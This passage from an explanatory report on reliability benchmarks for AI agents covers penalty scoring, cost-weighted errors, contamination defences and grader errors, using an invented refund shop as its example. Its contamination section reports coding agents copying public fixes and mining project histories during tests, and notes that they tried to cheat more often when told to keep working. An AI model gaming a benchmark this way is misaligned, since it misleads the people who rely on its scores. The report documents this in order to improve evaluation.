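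Rabanser and colleagues answer a general version of this objection. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent and could safely report complete confidence. But current agents are far from that accuracy on realistic tasks, and people keep building harder benchmarks. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do.

Princeton's own results support the objection more than this reply suggests. Across the 15 agents in the tracker, accuracy and the overall reliability score correlate at about 0.92. Part of that correlation comes from the Brier score, which rises with accuracy even if an agent's confidence becomes no more informative. For example, an agent that always reports 90% confidence scores 0.51 if it is right 40% of the time and 0.83 if it is right 80% of the time.

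The other metrics correlate less with accuracy, at about 0.43 for outcome consistency and 0.12 for robustness to rewording (0.42 on GAIA alone). With only 15 agents, none of these three correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero. Robustness is also a ratio, so a weak agent can get a perfect score by doing equally badly on the original and reworded tasks.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues emphasise differences between tasks, while the tracker compares agents. A model could be robust on every task it has mastered and still have a mediocre average because it has mastered only half the benchmark. When the Princeton researchers divided GAIA by difficulty, robustness to tool failures and format changes stayed roughly the same at each level, but robustness to rewording, the metric closest to the one Ashury-Tahan and colleagues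 used, varied.

The shop needs to know which types of request an agent handles every time. To find out, it has to run repeated and reworded versions of its requests. Once it has identified those types, it could test them less often. This testing would not show whether the agent's confidence is useful or how much its remaining mistakes would cost.

### Scoring that rewards admitting uncertainty

Suppose someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday and gives it one point for the right date and nothing otherwise. Picking a date at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks score models this way. A model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits it doesn't know, so developers who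 train for high scores encourage guessing.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers. The scorer chooses a confidence threshold t and tells the model what it is:

- a right answer scores 1;
- "I don't know" scores 0;
- a wrong answer scores −t / (1 − t).

If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3:

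| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |

The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 9 at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to t = 0, where any guess is worth making. Some school exams have long used the same principle. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-choice question, so random guesses scored zero on average.

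The penalty can change which model wins. When OpenAI presented the paper in September 2025, it compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last two rows of this table apply the penalties to its figures:

| SimpleQA, per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Abstained | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
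| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini wins by two points on accuracy, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. The negative scores are somewhat unfair to both models, because neither knew about a penalty when it answered. If the instructions had included one, they might have abstained more often.

Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer in AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions with scores from −100 to 100. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Grok 4 had the highest share of right answers, but Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first with a score of 4.8. Only three models scored above zero. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the launch results now mainly show that the scoring rule can change a ranking.

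A model that abstains from every question scores 0, which would have placed it near the top of that first leaderboard. Benchmarks with penalties should therefore also report how many questions each model answered and how many it got right. If every model answers every question, the penalty doesn't change the rankings, because the score then depends only on accuracy.

For the refund agent, abstaining means passing a request to staff. The original grader treats an unnecessary handover as a failure, the same as paying the wrong amount, so an uncertain agent loses nothing by trying. Under the new rule, the shop could give 1 for a correct result, 0 for an unnecessary handover and −3 for any other mistake. A handover that the policy requires would still earn 1. An agent that settles 80 requests correctly and gets 20 wrong scores 80 − 60 = 20. If it instead hands over 15 of those 20 and gets the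 other 5 wrong, it scores 80 − 15 = 65.

### Weighting errors by what they cost

A single penalty treats all mistakes alike, although sending a refund to a stranger is much worse than refusing a valid one. The shop can estimate what each kind of error costs and add up the total:

| Errors in 100 requests (invented) | Cost of each | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary handover | $5 | 8 | 1 |
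| Valid refund refused | $40 | 2 | 3 |
| Refund sent to the wrong customer | $2,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Total errors | | 10 | 5 |
| Total cost | | $120 | $2,125 |

Agent E makes half as many errors as D but costs the shop almost 18 times as much. If the shop instead used the severity weights from the Princeton study, counting the three kinds of error as low, medium and high, D's errors would add up to 3.0 and E's to 2.75, making E look slightly better. Those weights count a severe violation only four times as much as a minor one, whereas the shop believes its worst error costs 400 times as much as its mildest.

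Most of E's cost comes from one refund, which is weak evidence about how often E makes that mistake. With one case in 100 requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5%. The shop should publish the number of errors of each kind, so that readers can see when a total depends on only a few errors and can apply their own costs.

The same estimates help to choose t. If a handover costs h and a wrong decision costs w, the agent should act on its own only when its expected cost is lower than that of a handover:

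(1 − p) × w < h, which means p > 1 − h / w

If handing over a case costs $5, an agent should be at least 87.5% confident before refusing a $40 refund. The threshold of 75% suits errors that cost $20. If the likely mistake is a $2,000 refund to the wrong person, the agent needs to be 99.75% confident, and few self-reported confidence ratings are accurate enough for that threshold. The shop would do better to require a fixed identity check in such cases.

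### Minimum standards for each dimension

A combined score lets strength in one dimension make up for weakness in another. Two agents in Princeton's tracker both have an overall reliability of 0.80, but the first scores only 0.55 for outcome consistency and 0.96 for staying accurate when users reword their requests, while the second scores 0.69 and 0.80. A shop whose customers phrase requests in many different ways might reject the second agent, while a company that sends the same automated request every night would worry more about the first.

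Minimum standards prevent this kind of compensation. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require set levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal for banks. Each profile describes how independently an agent works, where it operates, which actions it may take, what controls contain it and what minimum performance levels it must meet. If the agent misses a safety minimum, the bank can't issue the profile, even if average performance is high. A new model, new tools or wider access can invalidate an existing profile. The proposal is a working draft, and there is no evidence yet that such profiles predict fewer failures.

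The refund shop might set these requirements for an agent that works without a reviewer:

| Requirement (invented) | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Average success | 95% |
| pass^8 on the most common types of request | 90% |
| Accuracy after rewording, compared with the original | 0.95 |
| Success on decisions with a stated confidence of 95% or more | 95% |
| Refunds to the wrong customer | None in 1,000 attempts |

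The shop would reject any agent that misses one of these and rank the others by expected cost per request. Agent E would fail on the last row regardless of its average.

Cut-offs have drawbacks too. An agent with a robustness of 0.94 is hardly worse than one with 0.95, and luck can decide whether it passes. Too many requirements may exclude every agent, including some that would make fewer mistakes than the current staff. The shop should be able to explain what each cut-off means for customers, and it can drop requirements that don't matter to them. For instance, Rabanser and colleagues note that consistency is undesirable in a brainstorming tool.

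The requirement for wrong-customer refunds is weaker than it looks. Even if the agent makes no such refunds in 1,000 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or three a day for a shop with 1,000 daily requests. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a level that no affordable benchmark could confirm for an AI agent. For errors this serious, the shop should have its payment software block any refund to an account other than the one that paid, and use the benchmark to check that the block works.

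## Keeping tasks out of training data and search results

Suppose the shop posts its 100 refund requests and their correct results online, so that suppliers can check its work. A year later, a supplier's agent scores 95 where earlier agents scored 80. The agent may have become better at refunds, but the tasks may also have lost their freshness in one of four ways:

| What happened | Sign | Main defence |
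|---|---|---|
| The answers entered the model's training data | The model can recite tasks, or does much better on old tasks than on new ones of the same kind | Secret tasks, or tasks written after the model's training |
| Close variants entered the training data | The score drops when the same problem appears in an unfamiliar form | New kinds of task as well as new details |
| The developer tuned the system on repeated scores | The score rises on this benchmark but not on related ones | Fewer and less detailed scores |
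| The agent found the answers online during the test | The log shows it opening a page that contains the answer | Blocked or filtered internet access |

### Answers and close variants in the training data

The simplest check is whether a model can reproduce a task or its answer from memory. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model could do this for some of the benchmark's tasks. But a model can benefit from having seen a task without being able to recite it, so builders also compare scores on old and new tasks. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites a 2023 test in which GPT-4 solved 10 of 10 older problems from the programming site Codeforces and 0 of 10 recent ones.

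A more careful version is to write a second benchmark, with new tasks that are made the same way as the originals and are equally hard. According to the blog tianpan.co (2026), researchers did this for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and found that contamination had inflated scores by up to 16 points across 20 models.

The comparison fails if the new tasks are harder. The same blog contrasts a model's score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified with its 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with more protection against contamination. SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also harder, so the gap doesn't show how much contamination contributed.

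For the refund benchmark, 100 new requests from this month's mail would serve as the twin. A drop from 95 to 83 is nearly three standard errors and probably not luck, but a drop to 90 could easily be luck.

Close variants of a test task, such as paraphrases or the same problem with different numbers, are harder to find than exact copies because a search for matching text misses them. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of AI competitions, proposes that no test example be too similar to any training example. Few benchmark builders can enforce this because model developers rarely publish their training data.

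Whether training on variants is a problem depends on what the score is used to claim. A supplier that trains its agent on thousands of other refund conversations has prepared it for the job, and the shop benefits. The score becomes misleading when somebody uses it as evidence of general reasoning, or when the variants are so close that the agent has effectively memorised the 100 test requests.

### Tuning on repeated scores

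A developer can fit a system to a test without seeing the questions. Suppose a supplier submits 20 versions of agent A, each with a true success rate of 80%. Their scores will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the highest score will average about 87%. If the supplier advertises the version with that score, it will still succeed only 80% of the time for customers. Truong and colleagues mention a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, and published only the strongest.

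The supplier also uses repeated scores to guide development, keeping each change that raises the score and dropping each one that lowers it. After enough rounds, the agent is tuned to these particular requests. In a test with yes-or-no answers, someone could even score well without reading the questions, by submitting random answers many times, keeping the sets that scored above 50% and combining them by majority vote.

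Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder rule in 2015 to limit this in prediction contests. The leaderboard changes only when a submission beats the best reported score by more than a set margin, and it then shows the new score rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the developer sees the old best score again. With a margin of 5 points, six submissions to the refund benchmark might go like this:

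| Submission (invented) | Actual score | Ordinary leaderboard | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 83 | 83 | 80 |
| 3 | 77 | 77 | 80 |
| 4 | 84 | 84 | 80 |
| 5 | 87 | 87 | 85 |
| 6 | 89 | 89 | 85 |

On the ordinary leaderboard, the supplier would keep the changes behind submissions 2 and 4, although the differences in score are probably due to luck. The Ladder does not reveal those differences. Blum and Hardt proved that, with the Ladder, the error in the best reported score grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

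The margin has to be large compared with the noise, and 5 points is too small for 100 requests. An agent with a true rate of 80% has about an 8% chance of scoring 86 or more, so if it were submitted 20 times unchanged, there is about an 80% chance that at least one submission would beat a reported score of 80 by more than 5 points. A 10-point margin lowers that 80% chance to about 5%, but the leaderboard would not show a real improvement from 80 to 88. A benchmark with more requests can use a smaller margin because its scores are less noisy.

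The Ladder also conflicts with publishing the number of successes on every task, which readers need to calculate pass^k. The shop can avoid this conflict by using two sets of requests. Kaggle, which hosts prediction contests, gives public feedback during a contest but decides the final ranking on a hidden set. Neither the Ladder nor a second set works for a benchmark whose answers are public, because developers can score themselves in private as often as they like.

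### Answers that agents look up during the test

An agent with internet access can find an answer that was never in its training data. Benchmarks of old software bugs are especially exposed because a fix for each one is already public. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the effect at Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, by having a second agent read 731 logs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max working on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of the logs, Opus found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's stored history, which included changes made after the bug report.

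Jain then removed the history and blocked the internet, except for sites that supply software packages:

| SWE-bench Pro | Ordinary harness | Restricted harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

The restrictions also stopped agents from reading documentation, which is a normal part of programming. Losing that access probably explains little of the drop, since the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point under the same restrictions. Cursor has a commercial interest in the result because it runs a rival benchmark built from private code, but it reported that its own model had the largest drop. Jain warns that the size of the gaps depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping.

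A model that often copies fixes may still be able to solve most of those tasks itself. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when it could no longer do so. If the restrictions didn't affect the other tasks, Opus could solve about three quarters of the tasks for which it had copied the fix.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six sets of medical questions and distinguished three levels of leakage. In the first, a search returns links to sites likely to host the benchmark. In the second, the agent opens a page with the question or its source. In the third, the page also gives the answer. They matched text to find copied questions and had a language model judge whether a page revealed the answer. Checked against human labels on one benchmark, this method found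 83.3% of the answer leaks with no false alarms.

Only the third level clearly helped the agent. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it found leaked answers to 507 of 2,089 questions. It got about 95% of those right, compared with 85% of the rest. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks raised its overall score by about 2.5 points.

The paper's estimate that leakage inflates scores by up to 4% is less convincing. It matches the gap on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the score was 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions with no leakage of any kind. But the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. On two other benchmarks, scores were higher on the questions without leakage, so questions with and without leakage probably differ in difficulty.

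In the same study, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam, MedQA. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks could hardly have changed its score. They would matter much more on a benchmark with questions the model couldn't already answer.

Builders can catch some leaks without reading every log by checking whether a gain on one benchmark also appears on others. One of Poolside's models gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend of training but didn't improve on other benchmarks, according to the company's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. The engineers found that the agent had been reading fixes from project histories that nobody had removed.

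### Comparing the defences

No single defence covers all four problems:

| Defence | Answers in training data | Close variants | Repeated tuning | Online lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Yes, until the tasks leak | No | Only with few scores | Yes, if the sources are offline too |
| Tasks dated after training | Yes | Partly | At first | No |
| Regular replacement | Yes, for new tasks | Partly | Yes | Partly |
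| Tasks generated from parameters | Yes | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Blocked internet access | No | No | No | Yes |

Held-out sets work until the tasks leave the builder's control. That can happen the first time a builder tests a commercial model, because every question goes to the company that runs it. Truong and colleagues point out that the company may log those questions and they may end up in training data, whereas a student remembers only part of an exam. A builder can ask the company not to keep its requests, or run the agent on its own computers if the model is available to download. Keeping tasks secret keeps scores meaningful, but there is no good evidence that it delays saturation.

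**Tasks based on recent facts** don't need to be secret when they are first released. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) introduces 335 questions for search agents that each depend on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. Checkers discarded a question if they could find the same evidence in older sources. Without search tools, every model scored below 2% on these questions, while up to 44.5% of the questions in the older BrowseComp could be answered from memory by at least one model given four attempts.

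With search, the 11 models scored 14 to 36 points lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones, so the new questions don't seem to be harder to research. The drop doesn't prove that the models had trained on BrowseComp's answers, because a model can also learn the underlying facts from other training text. Dated tasks also lose their protection over time. LiveBrowseComp is now on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, so later models can train on it and agents can look it up.

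**Regular replacement** deals with ageing but takes continuous work. LiveBench updates its questions monthly, LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contests, and SWE-rebench collects recent bugs from public code projects. Scores may then change because the new tasks are easier or harder. If the shop replaces 25 requests every quarter, it should rerun last quarter's best agent on the new set before saying that a new agent is better.

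**Generated tasks** are easy to replace. The shop could write a template for a refund request that varies the price, the number of days since purchase and the share paid by gift card. With 50 prices, 60 possible delays and 10 gift-card shares, a program could produce 30,000 requests and work out the correct refund for each. Memorising individual answers would then be useless, but a supplier could still train an agent on the template itself. The shop would have to hold back whole templates, such as one in which two people claim the same parcel, to test whether the agent can handle other kinds of request. Real customers also write about problems that no template covers.

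**Blocking internet access** is easy when the task doesn't need the web. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, agents have no network access, and Epoch AI removes all project history after the date of the bug report. Search agents need the web, so the builder has to filter what they can reach. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found that agents reached labelled answers on Hugging Face for about 3% of questions in three benchmarks. Accuracy on those questions fell when the researchers blocked the site.

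A list of blocked sites will miss some copies of exam questions, because they also spread through forums and study websites. Restricting agents to trusted sources doesn't always help. Valyu Deep Research opened no leaked answers in Wang and colleagues' MedQA test, possibly because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents. This makes the comparison fairer, but it no longer tests how well an agent searches the open web.

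### Whether rankings survive when scores do not

Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), has argued that rankings often hold up even when absolute scores don't. A shop choosing between two agents may therefore not care if both scores are 10 points too high.

The main historical evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark in which models identify what a photograph shows. Researchers had tuned models on the same test images for years. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. Models that had gained more on the old images had also gained more on the new ones, which suggests that the gains from years of tuning were real. Accuracy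 probably fell because the new images were somewhat harder.

Most of those image models had the same training set, so differences between them came largely from their design. Language models have different and mostly unknown training data. One may have trained on far more material relevant to a benchmark than another, which "threatens the validity of model rankings", according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

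Recent results support a weaker version of Hardt's claim. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the top seven of 18 configurations stayed the same under Cursor's restrictions, except that fourth and fifth swapped places. Lower down, Composer 2.5 fell from 9th to last and Opus 4.6 (max) rose from 15th to 8th. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order. Many of the lower scores were close together, so some of these changes in rank may be due to chance, but Composer's score fell by 7.5 points, much more than its neighbours' scores did.

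Another company, Superconductor, found that the top-ranked coding agent, Grok 4.5 (XHigh) in Cursor, fell to 8th once it could no longer access the solutions in the project history, and Composer 2.5 fell from 8th to 16th. For search agents, the rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, but with only 11 models, the difference could be chance. The same three models led both BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, but DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth.

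Rankings therefore seem to remain reliable when a leak helps every system about equally, but not for systems that exploit it much more than others do. A buyer can't tell from the leaderboard alone which case applies.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) proposes giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. This removes much of the advantage of earlier practice, and slides from Friday Talks (2025) report that different benchmarks then rank models very consistently. The method measures a model's potential, which is useful to a company that will train the model further. It doesn't help the refund shop much, since the shop wants to buy a finished agent and can't retrain most commercial models.

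### Private tasks with a public design

Hidden tasks make a benchmark's results harder to trust. If the shop announces that agent D beat agent E on 100 secret requests, E's supplier can't check whether the answers were right or whether the shop chose requests that suited D. Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private while publishing its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

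They take the SAT, the American university admissions test, as their example. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They class Stanford's HELM benchmark as open because it publishes its prompts and outputs, which also makes it easy to train on. Scale AI's SEAL benchmark hides its questions, which makes its results difficult to reproduce. Scale AI also sells training data, so its customers' models may have practised on similar tasks.

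Truong and colleagues acknowledge two opposing views. Supporters of full openness say any hidden part favours people with privileged access, and builders should handle contamination by adding new tasks. Supporters of full secrecy think preventing models from memorising the test matters more than reproducibility. Full secrecy is hard to accept for benchmarks that influence purchases or regulation, because outsiders can't tell an honest secret test from a bad one.

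Truong and colleagues go too far in treating scoring thresholds and the method of combining scores as content to be kept private. They cite economic models in which uncertainty about the scoring weights pushes people to work on several goals instead of gaming one. But an agent can't decide sensibly when to hand a refund to staff unless it is told how the benchmark penalises mistakes. The shop should publish its scoring rule and hide only the requests and their correct results.

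A benchmark builder can also make the secret part easier to audit. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose that test writers publish a hash of each test in advance. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character changes the code. The writers later release some of the tasks, so anyone can recalculate the codes and confirm that nobody changed those tasks after seeing the results. Wohnig and colleagues are promoting their own platform, PeerBench, but a builder can use this method without joining.

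For the refund benchmark, the shop could publish its policy, grader, scoring rule and 20 practice requests, along with a separate hash for each of the 100 secret requests. Every quarter it would stop scoring 25 of the secret requests and publish them with their correct results, so that suppliers could challenge any mistakes. The hashes would show that the shop hadn't altered the requests, but not that it had chosen them fairly, so it should also let an outsider check how it drew them from the mail.

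## Checking the answer key and the grader before release

Suppliers can't point out mistakes in refund requests they haven't seen, so the shop has to find those mistakes itself.

A grader can reject correct work (a false negative) or accept incorrect work (a false positive). Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a study that found both. Researchers at Northwestern University had AI agents repair 112 real security bugs. Benchmarks in this field often accept a repair if the input that used to crash the program no longer does. By that standard, the newest Claude model in the study succeeded about 90% of the time, but it passed the tests the software's maintainers wrote for the real repair only about 61% of the time. For one bug in the programming language PHP, a patch that throws an error whenever the input looks unusual stops the crash but also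 breaks calls that PHP should handle.

In another case, an agent wrote a correct fix along with its own test. The test conflicted with the maintainers' test file, so the benchmark recorded a failure.

### How grading errors change scores

Let p be an agent's true success rate, r the share of correct attempts that the grader rejects, and a the share of incorrect attempts that it accepts. Then:

measured score = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × a

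If the shop's grader rejects 5% of correct attempts and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, the scores come out like this:

| True success rate (invented) | Measured score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 90% | 86.5% |
| 100% | 95% |

Weak agents look better than they are and strong ones look worse. The gap between any two agents shrinks by 15%, so the shop needs more attempts to tell them apart.

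The formula assumes the grader makes errors at the same rate for every agent, but a wrong answer key affects some agents more than others. Suppose the shop's policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery, but the key's writer counted from the order date. An agent that makes the same mistake gets full marks, and one that reads the policy correctly fails.

Errors in the answer key also lower the highest score an agent can get. If 5 of the 100 requests have the wrong recorded result, a perfect agent scores about 95 in every run, and its pass^8 is about 95% too. Because it fails the same five requests each time, it appears unable to handle certain kinds of request, even though those failures come from the key and don't measure its reliability.

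Wrong keys matter most for the easy requests that a reliability benchmark needs. If each agent attempts 100 such requests ten times, the shop can normally distinguish an agent that fails about 10 of the 1,000 attempts from one that fails about once. But five wrong keys add 50 false failures to each total, so the shop would see roughly 60 failures against 51 and probably conclude that the agents are about equally good.

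In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took questions from 15 older benchmarks, many of which people considered solved, and removed or corrected the faulty ones. Leading models still failed some of the remaining questions, including elementary maths problems. Before the cleaning, such failures were easy to dismiss as errors in the answer key.

Grading errors that vary from run to run accumulate over repeated attempts. If a language model grader randomly rejects 2% of correct attempts, a perfect agent still averages 98%, but its pass^8 is only 85% because the grader must accept all eight attempts. Randomly accepting incorrect attempts inflates pass@k. If the grader accepts 10% of them, an agent that never succeeds has a pass@8 of 57%.

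### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, the benchmark of real bugs from public code projects, shows how hard grading errors are to remove. Each task gives the agent a bug report and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs two sets of hidden tests, one to check that the agent fixed the bug and the other to check that everything else still works. The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix.

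Many of these tests turned out to be unfair. For one task, the bug report is about a function in the scikit-learn library that ignores one of its settings. To pass, an agent has to make the function issue a warning with the exact wording the developers later agreed on in a discussion the agent can't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks with the help of SWE-bench's creators. The company had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or more excluded a task. This ruled out 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest.

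GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Some of the increase came from the new benchmark's larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It picked out the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults:

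| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentions |
| Tests check things the description leaves out | 18.8% | The description covers one bug, but the tests check the repair of three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tasks are more common among those. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, partly because three people had already checked every task, but the audit suggests that this estimate was too low.

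The true rate could also be higher than 16%. Nobody audited the other 362 tasks, and an audit of tasks that models failed can't reveal tests that accept incorrect work, since models pass those. Such tests are common in public data sets for training coding agents, where Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* reports that nearly a third of the tasks accept a wrong repair.

If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect agent would score about 84%. But a later model scored 93.9%, so it failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks and must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. Some models may have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code, while others remembered them. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't mention. In its reasoning,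 the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

Contamination can hide a false ceiling, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass even an unfair test. That model also has an advantage over one that has only the description. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers switch to SWE-bench Pro.

### SWE-bench Pro

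SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has larger tasks. The original repairs changed an average of 107 lines across four files, according to the paper *SWE-Bench Pro*. When the benchmark launched, the best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored only about 23%. Eight months later, the top score on its 731 public tasks was 80.3%.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and describes the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents examined each flagged task, ran its tests and read the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinion before looking at the automatic analysis.

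| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | Number | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 286 | 39.1% |
| Broken, according to AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Broken, according to engineers | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. The estimate doesn't count any faults in the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag.

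As with SWE-bench Verified, the top score is higher than a benchmark with this many broken tasks should allow. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 tasks. Even on the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them. The agent review found about 30 tasks whose main fault was that the tests accepted incomplete work, which could explain some of these passes. In the rest, the model probably guessed a hidden requirement or had access to the original fix. Cursor's study, for example, found that Claude Opus 4.8 copied public fixes in more than half of its attempts at SWE-bench Pro.

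OpenAI attributes the faults in both benchmarks to the bug reports and tests they were built from. Developers write these for colleagues who can ask questions, and a test that confirms one particular repair may reject another that works equally well. Careful filtering didn't solve this problem for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI published the audit on 8 July, the day before it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

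### What developers report instead

No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1, according to InfoQ (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 56% and 68% for the same model on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, which it combines with SWE-Atlas-QnA in its index of coding agents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compares models on FrontierSWE v2, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and GPT-6 Astra 65.5%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited FrontierCode 2.0 when it launched GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

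FrontierCode comes closest to what OpenAI asked for. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) say that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks for the first version and spent more than 40 hours on each. The grader checks whether a maintainer would accept the code, based on its style and scope as well as whether it works. The best model at launch scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

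Cognition, which makes FrontierCode and also sells a coding agent, reports that the benchmark makes 81% fewer errors than others. Its announcement applies this figure to false positives in one place and to all grading errors in another, so it is unclear which one the company measured. Cognition doesn't plan to publish the tasks, which makes the claim hard for outsiders to check.

One of its examples shows how a stricter definition of good work can cause new disputes. The task is to add a function called LOG_WARNING and use it wherever the program prints a warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output is identical, but the solution fails because it could break if someone later changed the function. A maintainer may be right to reject it, but failing it would be a false negative if the benchmark is meant to measure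 whether the model can write a working program.

### Faults in other benchmarks

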